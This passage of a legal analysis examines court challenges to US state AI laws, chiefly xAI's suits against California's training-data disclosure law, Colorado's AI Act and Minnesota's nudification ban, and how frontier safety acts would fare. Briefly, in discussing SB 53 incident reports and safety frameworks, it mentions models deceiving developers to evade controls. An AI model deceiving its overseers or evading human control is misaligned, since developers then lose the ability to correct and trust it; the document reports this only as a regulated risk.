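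But xAI never identified the secret it would lose. Trade secret law requires an owner to describe the secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in theory, but xAI had given him only "generalizations and hypotheticals", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company can fix this problem by filing the confidential details under seal, which courts allow. xAI would find it harder to explain why its summary must reveal more than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

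Even if a developer proved that the law takes its property, a court might not block the law. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts should not block a taking as long as the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation. The developer could then win money and still have to publish the information the law requires.

This claim is weaker against the frontier acts than against AB 2013, because the frontier acts let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Developers also knew about these acts before building most of the models the acts will cover, so they have less reason to expect secrecy.

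### The vagueness claim

A law violates due process if people cannot tell what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 defines neither "dataset" nor "data point" and that "high-level summary" could mean almost anything. It also argued that developers cannot know when a summary is complete, because the law's list of twelve topics is "not limited to" those twelve. xAI also asked whether it had to report on systems it licensed from others.

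On the evidence so far, Bernal was not persuaded that the law is too vague. He reasoned that the twelve topics show what a summary should contain, that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty, and that an open-ended list of factors can still give fair warning. He declined to decide whether the law covers licensed systems because xAI had not said that it used any. He described the challenge as limited to xAI's own situation, although the company's motion had also called the law vague on its face.

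The statute refers in some places to data used to "train" a system and in others to data used in its "development", and he left the uncertainty for later because he wanted evidence of what legislators and the industry mean by each term. A guideline from the attorney general on how much detail the law requires would probably answer most of xAI's objections, and would also show whether the three companies' existing summaries are enough.

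### The appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March 2026, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. In its opening brief in May, xAI concentrated on a weak point in the ruling. Bernal had recognised that consumer curiosity is not enough and, in xAI's account, California had offered no other interest. Yet he refused the injunction because the state might later show that the law was justified, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises the argument. This objection has some force. The state has to justify a restriction under Central Hudson, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that a party with the burden of proof at trial also bears it at the injunction stage. Bernal arguably held gaps in California's evidence against xAI.

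California answered in July that the summaries contain factual information for people choosing a model, which it called "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It asked for a more lenient test than Bernal had used and said xAI still had not named a secret it would have to publish. The state also argued that the summaries would help people see where a system's biases or limitations come from. Customers may well want to know this, but the argument gives some support to xAI's claim that the law is about bias. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

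Several groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs for California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit joined by a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, argued that *Zauderer* should apply. It listed interests beyond consumer choice, including public health, privacy and the discovery of child abuse images in training data. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which normally defends speech against government control, also supported the state. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about products circulate.

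MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) filed jointly with AI researchers, who said that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data. CAIDP's page about the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), argues that removing certain training data is probably the best protection against a model that helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and that outsiders cannot check whether a developer has done so.

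These extra interests may not help California much if the court keeps Bernal's test. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court said that a court applying Central Hudson may consider only the interests that the state itself put forward. Under a more lenient test, the judges could more freely consider interests suggested only by supporters.

At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which credits Reuters for the exchange. Her question bears on the statute's most awkward feature, its open-ended list. But a single question is a poor guide to the result, and three-judge panels must follow the circuit's published decisions, including *Stolfi* and the climate disclosure ruling, which came out nine days before the hearing. Facts about what went into a product seem at least as relevant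 to its users as a company's emissions are to investors. A panel that wanted to call AB 2013's summaries noncommercial would have to explain how they differ from emissions disclosures.

### Publishing a safety framework

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 each impose several duties, and a court would judge each duty separately. The frameworks are public documents, so under Bernal's approach they would get strict scrutiny unless they are commercial speech. A state could argue that they help customers. For example, a bank that builds its services on a model has good reason to ask how the developer protects the model from theft and decides that it is safe to deploy. But Bernal's reasoning was about what users want to know, and the frameworks exist mainly to protect people who may never use the model, such as victims of a cyberattack.

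A state would also compare a framework to the existing company policies that the *X Corp.* panel thought might be commercial speech. A challenger would answer that a company with no policy on a model evading human control must now write one and publish it.

The publication duty would probably survive under Central Hudson. Protecting the public from mass casualties is clearly a substantial interest, and publication lets outsiders notice when a company breaks its own rules. The duty might well fail under strict scrutiny, because the state could collect the frameworks and inspect them privately. The duty to follow a framework is much less vulnerable to challenge than the duty to publish one, because it governs conduct. Regulators already require hazardous chemical plants to write and follow safety plans. xAI published a frontier AI framework, dated 30 December 2025, and has not sued over that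 requirement.

### Publishing a catastrophic-risk assessment

The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the part of the three acts most open to legal challenge. They require developers to forecast a disaster that has never happened, on terms the legislature set, and the Ninth Circuit has already objected to much the same combination in SB 261. These forecasts are also less closely tied to a purchase than a list of training data is, because customers mostly want to know whether a model will work well for them.

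California has some good answers. The design code decision did not rule out reports on physical risks, and SB 53 lets a developer disagree with the state about how dangerous its models are. The law penalises materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so officials cannot simply substitute their own forecast for the developer's.

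The burden is also small for companies that already publish such information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cited the technical documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI issue with their models. But voluntary publication is weak evidence for a legal duty, because the First Amendment protects a company's choice to stop discussing a risk.

If a court applied Central Hudson, California's interest in preventing disasters would be much stronger than an interest in satisfying consumer curiosity, but the state would have little evidence that publication prevents them. SB 53 has applied for less than a year. The act also weakens the state's case in one respect by having large developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. A challenger would ask why the same arrangement could not work for released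 models.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislatures to ask for facts. A legislature could do this by requiring developers to publish which tests they ran, who ran them and what the scores were, without an overall verdict on catastrophic risk. This requirement would be easier to defend, and independent researchers might find the scores more useful than a company's summary. But a list of tests can leave out the most important judgment, which is whether the results were good enough to release the model.

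### Confidential incident reports

Incident reports go to a government office, and most describe events that have already happened. Bernal's reasoning for strict scrutiny began with the fact that AB 2013 makes a company speak directly to the public, which incident reporting does not do. Airlines and drug makers have long reported accidents and side effects to their regulators, so a ruling against AI incident reports would be hard to limit to AI. The trade secret claim is also weak, because the state does not pass the secret on to competitors.

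Confidentiality is not a complete defence, since it did not save the design code's assessments. But those assessments required opinions about lawful content, and most incident reports do not. Under SB 53, the reports closest to opinion are those about a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The developer must report such an incident only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the company has to judge that risk before the deadline. A developer could conceivably challenge this category alone, but it would still have to report injuries and model thefts.

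New York's filing of owners and contacts is safer still. It resembles the registration that states ask of many ordinary businesses.

### Outside audits

Illinois's audit duty raises separate issues about the examination itself and what the developer publishes afterwards. Letting an auditor read documents is conduct, so the free speech claim against it is weak. A developer might instead bring a property claim based on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which xAI cites in its training data case. There the Supreme Court held that California took property when it made farms admit union organisers. But the Court also said that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. SB 315 also allows limits on copying, which should protect a developer's secrets.

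Publication carries more risk, because a developer may have to publish a report in which the auditor accuses it of breaking the law. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled against a federal requirement that some companies say their products had not been found "DRC conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in the Congo. The judges objected that companies had to condemn their own goods. Illinois could reply that its auditors check compliance with a company's own framework and reporting duties, much as a financial auditor checks accounts, and do not rule on whether its models are dangerous. The state could also avoid most of the problem by having the auditor send the report to a regulator to publish, because the speech would then be the government's own.

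### If a court struck down one duty

If a court strikes down part of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the law's severability clause favours keeping whatever remains workable. A general Illinois statute has a similar effect. California courts ask whether the invalid part is separate in its wording, whether the rest can function without it, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest alone. The requirement to summarise risk assessments easily meets these conditions. Without it, a developer would still have to publish its framework and the basic facts about each model, report incidents and, in Illinois, hire an auditor.

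Losing the frameworks would do more damage, because the annual audit and some of the penalties depend on them. A court could avoid this by striking down only the duty to publish a framework and leaving the duties to write and obey one. Officials would then need another way to see the framework, and journalists and researchers could no longer compare a company's conduct with its promises. If a court struck down only the audit, Illinois would have roughly the same law as New York.

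### Possible outcomes for the frontier acts

If xAI won broadly, the court would hold that compelled speech is commercial only when it proposes a sale or states the terms of one. Strict scrutiny would then apply to AB 2013 and to every public document that the frontier acts require. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers on California's side think such a ruling is unlikely but fear its consequences. Because *Stolfi* binds the panel, the ruling is more plausible from a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges or from the Supreme Court.

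A narrow win for xAI could rest on California's failure to show a strong enough interest in training data, on a trade secret that xAI has properly identified, or on the law's open-ended list of topics. It would do little to weaken the frontier acts, which have a more serious purpose, allow redactions and define catastrophic risk in numbers. The first ground would still matter to them, because a state would have to present evidence early in a case, when there is none yet for a new safety law.

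A loss for xAI would help the states most if the court adopted *Zauderer*. Requirements to disclose basic facts about a model would then be fairly secure, but challengers could still attack required risk summaries as controversial. If the court simply agreed with Bernal that xAI had not yet proved enough, developers could keep suing under *Central Hudson* with a reasonable hope of success.

| Duty | Broad win for xAI | Narrow win for xAI | Loss for xAI |
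|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model | Likely to fall | Probably stands | Stands |
| Publish a safety framework | Likely to fall; duty to follow it may remain | Stands if the state shows a benefit | Probably stands |
| Publish risk assessment summaries | Very likely to fall | Vulnerable | Still open to challenge |
| Report incidents to the state | Probably stands | Stands | Stands |
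| Undergo an audit (Illinois) | Examination probably stands; published report at risk | Probably stands | Probably stands |

The table applies Ninth Circuit precedent to all three states, but of the three, only California has courts that must follow it. Precedent in New York is more favorable to disclosure laws. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the Second Circuit applied *Zauderer* to Vermont's labels for products containing mercury, even though the state wanted to protect health and the environment, not correct deception. In 2006, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, struck down that state's "18" stickers for sexually explicit video games because they conveyed a contested opinion. An Illinois developer could use that case against a published audit report, and more easily against a risk summary.

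No outcome in xAI's case would automatically suspend SB 53. A developer would have to challenge that act separately, or California would have to stop enforcing it voluntarily, as it did with SB 261. A ruling on the injunction would not end the dispute over AB 2013. If xAI loses, the case returns to Bernal, and the company can describe its datasets under seal and try to turn its "distinct possibility" into a win.

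## xAI and the Justice Department against Colorado's AI Act

On 9 April 2026, five weeks after Judge Bernal refused to block California's training data law, xAI sued Colorado over a broader statute, the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. xAI brought claims it had not made in California, including one that would limit any state's power over a model that a company trains elsewhere and sells nationwide. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. No court has ruled on these claims, because Colorado agreed to suspend the law and then replaced it.

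### What SB 24-205 required

The Act applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. Such decisions concerned education, jobs, lending, government services, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services. A general-purpose model could easily qualify, because its output counted as a substantial factor if someone used it as a basis for the decision. xAI accepted that the Act covered Grok, since recruiters can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents.

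Developers and deployers (the businesses that use these systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. It exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

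Developers also had to tell deployers and the public how they assessed and reduced the risk. If they learned that a system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, they had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Deployers had to adopt a risk-management policy, assess each system's impact and tell people when it played a part in a decision about them. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and each violation carried a penalty of $20,000. The Act combined a duty of care, which is a design or output rule, with several disclosure duties.

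### The complaint and the federal intervention

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six claims against Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. Two rest on the First Amendment: that the duty of care would change what Grok expresses, and that the disclosures compel speech on a contested subject. Two rest on the Commerce Clause, and the others on vagueness and equal protection.

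Developers and academics already publish studies of bias, including one in which Anthropic found that its Claude 2 model sometimes favoured women and non-white people in simulated decisions. xAI argued that Colorado therefore had little need to compel more disclosure, and that the state could test the models itself and publish the results. Developers could repeat this argument against the frontier acts, but the suggestion that a state run its own tests would be weaker there. Officials can test a public chatbot for bias fairly cheaply, but they cannot examine an unreleased model, or the security around it, without the developer's cooperation.

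On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case. This was the Trump administration's first step in court to limit states' power over AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies are of general public importance. Weiser did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the motion the same day. The department raised only equal protection claims. In the department's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), an official accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology".

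### The stay and the replacement law

Three days later Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, Colorado and the Justice Department. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes this as a federal court blocking the Act, but Chung did not find any part of the Act likely to be unconstitutional. He reasoned that a pause would save the parties the cost of litigation and would not harm anyone else.

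The order, reproduced in Clearinghouse's litigation database record *xAI v. Weiser*, requires xAI to request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to implement the law. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days afterwards, so companies keep their immunity for that period even if xAI loses. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order's wording does not limit the protection to one company.

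The order also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 in the same legislative session, and Colorado soon passed one, SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. Xikis explains in *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* that the new law concentrates on automated decision-making technology and drops the wider governance duties for high-risk systems. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* calls the law business-friendly and says it focuses on notice to consumers.

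SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Weiser's office scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for 26 October. In mid-November the case was still on hold and xAI had not asked for an injunction, so the new law will probably take effect before the state can enforce it. xAI will have to rewrite much of its complaint before it seeks an injunction, because the complaint attacks provisions that Colorado has repealed. If xAI accepts the new law and never seeks an injunction, the order would have no end date, and Colorado would have to ask the court to lift it.

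### How far the lawsuit caused the repeal

Colorado replaced the Act five weeks after xAI sued, but state leaders had wanted to change it from the start. xAI documented their doubts to discredit the Act. Governor Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed it in May 2024, and within weeks he, Weiser and the bill's sponsor promised to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser asked for a delay until January 2027. Weiser called the bill "really problematic" that August, and legislators then postponed it to 30 June 2026 in a special session. In March 2026, the month before the lawsuit, Polis released replacement text from a working group.

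Some evidence suggests that the lawsuit did influence lawmakers. They had failed to agree on a rewrite in both the regular and special sessions of 2025, and when xAI sued, nobody had introduced a bill to amend the Act in the 2026 session. But that session ended in mid-May, six weeks before the Act was due to take effect, so lawmakers already had a deadline. The stay may even have relieved the pressure, because it prevented Weiser from enforcing the old Act in June. The parties had justified the request for it partly by the prospect that the legislature would change the law.

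The lawsuit therefore probably contributed little to the repeal. Its clearer effect was to suspend the replacement law, which Weiser could otherwise have enforced from January. Developers cannot count on the same result elsewhere, because Weiser shared many of xAI's objections and agreed to the pause. In contrast, California's attorney general has defended the training data law through an appeal, and New York is hiring staff to enforce the RAISE Act.

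### State power over models trained elsewhere

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not legislated. The leading recent case on this doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in pens too small to turn around in. Few of those farms were in California, so farmers in other states bore nearly all the cost. The Supreme Court still ruled against them, five to four.

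States may not favour their own businesses over outsiders, a rule that the Court placed at the "very core" of the doctrine. The pork producers conceded that California treated all farmers alike, and xAI did not allege this kind of discrimination either. xAI did point out that none of the major developers has its headquarters in Colorado, but that would not have been enough to show discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court upheld a ban on oil producers running petrol stations in the state, even though every producer affected was from elsewhere.

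The producers mainly argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected a rule that broad, since many ordinary state laws affect companies elsewhere. But in a footnote the majority distinguished laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state.

xAI built its claim on that footnote. The Colorado Act protected residents wherever they happened to be, so xAI imagined a healthcare company with no headquarters in Colorado that uses Grok at a clinic in another state. If a visiting Coloradan became the subject of a medical decision there, xAI might be liable in Colorado. The company cited *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), in which the Eighth Circuit ruled against a Minnesota law that covered precious metals trades with Minnesota residents anywhere in the world.

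Colorado had a good answer, because its Act applied only to developers doing business in the state, and xAI admitted having many users there, which connected the company to Colorado. A court could also address the problem of the travelling patient by exempting decisions made outside Colorado, without blocking the rest of the Act.

The frontier acts do not depend on where a customer lives, so xAI's best example does not apply to them. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so California can argue that it is regulating conduct within its own borders. New York and Illinois have weaker territorial claims because their laws affect how engineers in California test and secure models. New York can reply that the RAISE Act covers only models with some presence in the state, and that a company can avoid the law by staying out of the market, as a pork producer could in *Ross*.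 A state that tried to stop a developer with no local staff or customers from training a model would come much closer to what the footnote describes.

Even a law that treats everyone alike and applies only within the state's borders can unduly burden interstate commerce. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), it is invalid if that burden is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Ross*, five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, which would normally have let their case continue. But one of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges cannot weigh economic costs against moral objections to cruelty, and her vote decided the case for California. Six justices still accepted that courts should apply the *Pike* test in general.

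A developer can argue that making a separate model for one state is harder than raising some pigs to California's standard and selling the others elsewhere. A company that trains one model for the whole country cannot cheaply train another for Colorado, so if Colorado's rule changes the model, it changes the product for everyone. Two states could also make incompatible demands, for example if one required developers to reduce differences between racial groups and another forbade them to adjust for race. xAI added that Colorado had made no findings that AI systems were discriminating, and that older laws already banned discrimination in hiring and housing.

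Colorado can answer that a duty of care does not require developers to build a separate model for the state. Developers routinely use filters and instructions to change a trained model's behaviour, and they can withhold a feature from one state. *Ross* also repeated that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market rather than any company's preferred way of operating. In February 2025 Judge Otis Wright dismissed a Commerce Clause claim against California's climate disclosure laws, which also cover many companies based outside the state.

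The burden argument is much weaker against the frontier acts, because they mainly require documents and reports. Their definitions are so similar that a developer could use largely the same framework in all three states. Preventing mass deaths is also a more important benefit than the one California defended in *Ross*.

A challenger's best reply would be that under *Pike*, courts count only local benefits. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court gave no weight to Illinois's wish to protect shareholders who lived in other states. Most victims of an AI disaster might live outside Illinois, so an Illinois judge might count only part of the benefit. The state could respond that any attack on national infrastructure would put its residents at risk, and that one audit a year costs little for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

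### The federal equal protection claim

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give people equal protection of the laws, and courts apply strict scrutiny when a state classifies people by race. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) divides the Justice Department's case into a claim that Colorado compelled discrimination and a claim that the state authorised it.

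The first claim concerns unequal results that nobody intended. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans for anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 5%, and applicants from one racial group have lower savings on average. The bank then approves a smaller share of that group. The department argued that liability for such a gap would push companies to set a different cut-off for each group, which is intentional discrimination. When jobs or college places are limited, helping one group this way means turning away people from another.

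Colorado could reply that its Act covered only "unlawful" effects. Under existing discrimination law, a business can often defend an unequal result by showing that the practice serves a real need and that no less discriminatory alternative would work as well. A developer can also reduce a gap without considering anyone's race, for example by removing a misleading input. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted liability for unintended effects under federal housing law but warned that racial quotas could raise serious constitutional problems. The outcome would probably depend on what the Act made companies do in practice, but no company ever had to comply with it.

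The second claim, about the diversity exemption, looks stronger. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended racial preferences in university admissions and was sceptical of using race to make up for discrimination in society at large. Colorado could still argue that it had only left the exempted systems out of one statute, and that federal law continued to forbid employers from choosing staff by race. A win for the department on this point might also have been awkward for xAI, because if the court had removed only the exemption, the duty of care would have survived and covered more systems.

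None of this helps against a rule on catastrophic risk. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 classify developers by computing power and revenue, not people by race or sex. An equal protection claim would therefore get rational basis review, under which a legislature can easily justify starting with the largest companies. The federal government would also lose its automatic right to join the case, because the 1964 Act gives that right only when there is a claim of discrimination on grounds such as race or sex. It would need the judge's permission to intervene, or its own legal ground for suing the state.

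### Vagueness and "reasonable care"

xAI argued that companies could not tell what SB 24-205 required. It questioned how far back "historical discrimination" went, when an AI system became a "substantial factor" in a decision, and what "reasonable care" involved. It also objected that Weiser would write the rules and enforce them.

Reasonable care is a familiar standard from negligence law, where juries apply it to drivers and doctors. Courts also tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because companies can ask a regulator for guidance. The Act presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if it met the statute's other requirements and any rules that Weiser adopted. xAI answered that Grok produces speech, so the Act had to be more precise than an ordinary business rule.

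The company's argument about discrimination itself was stronger, because researchers use dozens of conflicting measures of fairness. In the bank example, one measure requires the same cut-off for everyone, and another requires the same approval rate for each group. If risk differs between the groups, the model will usually fail one of these measures. A developer could take great care and still not know which measure Colorado wanted it to meet.

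Catastrophic risk is easier to define. The frontier acts specify the deaths, injuries, property damage and kinds of incident that count, and nobody disputes that a chemical attack is harmful. They also require large developers to follow their own frameworks rather than imposing a general duty of reasonable care. A vagueness claim would have to focus on narrower phrases, such as "materially increased" risk, and courts often accept such phrases in business law.

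A stricter law could be easier to challenge. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against mass-casualty harms. Developers would have known which harms to guard against, but it was much less clear how much testing was enough for an event that had never happened. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by naming tests or standards that satisfy the duty.

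### The executive order and the task force

President Trump singled out Colorado's law in an executive order of 11 December 2025, four months before xAI sued, warning that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results." The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws, and it directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of onerous state laws by 11 March 2026. Cooper and colleagues noted that the list had still not appeared at the end of April.

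An executive order cannot displace a state law on its own. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal laws and treaties above state law, but not a president's policies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas obey an international court's judgment by memorandum, because Congress had not passed a law to enforce it. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only with power that Congress gave them. The order could therefore send government lawyers to court, but they would still need a legal ground other than the order, such as equal protection.

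The task force's part in the Colorado case is unclear. The department's April statement quoted the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but did not mention the task force. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that again singled out the Colorado Act, which the state had already repealed.

An internal memo of 13 October then folded the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), which credits the news site Nextgov. The name follows a presidential order requiring federal documents to call AI "super intelligence". The new group still challenges state laws, but it also directs prosecutions of people and companies that use AI for crimes such as fraud.

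On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department also said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. This policy makes preemption harder to argue, because a state law can hardly conflict with federal safety rules that do not exist. In *Puerto Rico v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to infer preemption from the absence of federal regulation.

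### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could override the state acts more directly than a lawsuit could, but its attempts had failed by the time the Justice Department joined xAI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Republican leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, arguing that conflicting state laws would hold back American AI. OpenAI published its blueprint that June, but neither document has legal force.

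The effect of a future statute would depend on its wording. A ban on state rules about "model development" would probably displace the Illinois audit requirement and the duty to follow a safety framework, since both govern how a company builds and tests its models. States could argue that transparency reports at release and incident reports about models already in use concern deployment instead. A ban on all state regulation of frontier models would leave little room for that argument.

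Congress could block the state acts without replacing them with federal safety rules. When it deregulated airlines in 1978, it also stopped states from regulating fares so they could not undo the deregulation. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to legislate, and that a valid preemption law must regulate private parties. A bill that gave developers a federal right to build and sell models free of state safety rules would probably meet that condition.

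## xAI against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Congress has not overridden the states' AI laws, so developers still have to challenge them in court one at a time. On 27 July 2026 xAI brought its third such suit in seven months, against a Minnesota law that penalises companies whose software makes fake nude images of real people. The law regulates a product's design or output, which the three frontier acts do not, so the case is the closest test so far of a law that would require frontier models to refuse dangerous requests. A trial judge left the ban in force in September, and an appeals court suspended it in October. Neither court decided whether the First Amendment protects what a model produces.

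### What the law bans

Minnesota's ban, House File 1606, passed the House by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). It took effect on 1 August. A company may not let people use its website, app or program to "nudify" an image, which means making it show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The ban covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person shown. Intimate parts include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, such as ordinary photo-editing software.

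Under this law, the company faces a penalty of up to $500,000 per violation, but the user who asked for the image faces none. Constantin (2026) explains in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that liability is strict, so a company can be liable for an image it forbade and tried to prevent.

Minnesota targeted the tools because older laws mostly punish the people who make or spread the images, and victims often cannot identify those people. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites evidence given to legislators that more than half of victims do not know who was responsible. One witness said that a trusted friend had made pornographic images of her and more than 80 other women. Legislators also heard an estimate that one new editing tool, which the state identifies as Grok's, produced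 about 3 million realistic sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

### The complaint

xAI relies only on the First Amendment. It accepts that Minnesota may ban the distribution of fake nudes without the subject's consent, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026), but argues that this law covers far more. The definition of an intimate part includes areas that people routinely show in public. There is no exception for consent, even when users edit pictures of themselves, and none for art, medicine or politics. A company that makes good-faith efforts to block such images gets no protection.

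Because the ban depends on what a picture shows, xAI calls it a content-based restriction that must survive strict scrutiny. It suggests that Minnesota could instead rely on its existing deepfake law and the federal Take It Down Act, which makes websites remove nonconsensual intimate images on request. xAI also argues that the ban is overbroad. A court can strike down a law that restricts a substantial amount of protected speech, even if the state could lawfully ban some of what the challenger does. One of xAI's examples of such speech is a satirical image of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

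The company says it already forbids users to nudify real people. In 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. xAI offers these figures as proof that it enforces its rules, but Minnesota argues that they show enforcement after the fact does not work.

### Minnesota's answer

Minnesota argues that Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, is a tool, and that the law bans only one of its features. It quotes a court that compared selling software that breaks copyright locks to selling lock picks to bookshop burglars. In the state's view, xAI is not speaking when Grok makes an image, and it cannot rely on its users' rights because it prohibits the images those users want. The state adds that adults can still photograph themselves nude, and satirists can still use editing software.

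The law seems to regulate content at least partly, despite the argument that it regulates only a feature. Nobody can tell whether Grok has broken the law without looking at the picture, and the same kind of edit is legal if it adds a hat. Minnesota's claim that the law exempts parody is doubtful, because image generators can now make satire look real.

The state could still win under strict scrutiny, at least for the worst images. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit, which is hearing xAI's appeal, applied that test to the conviction of a man who had put a girl's face on a picture of adults having sex. It upheld the conviction because no milder measure would have protected her. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court likewise upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images, but partly because that law required intent and a lack of consent, which the nudification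 ban does not require.

Strict liability may be the law's weakest point. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, writes that the appeal may settle what state of mind a state must prove before it holds an AI company liable. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that he knew its contents, because shops would otherwise sell only the books they had inspected. A developer that risks $500,000 for each failure might similarly refuse to edit any photograph taken on a beach. Minnesota replies that xAI knows Grok makes illegal images in large numbers and admits that it can turn the feature off. That is a good argument against a company that leaves the feature on, but it is weaker when a company's safeguards occasionally fail.

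### From the trial court to the Eighth Circuit

Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. xAI sued nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and he concluded that a company in real danger of irreparable harm would have sued sooner. He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

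By then xAI had changed Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota, which made its claim of urgent harm less convincing, as eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports. The change also weakens an argument xAI made against Colorado, that one state's rule would in practice alter its product for the whole country.

The Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on the injunction. In the Colorado case, it had joined as a party.

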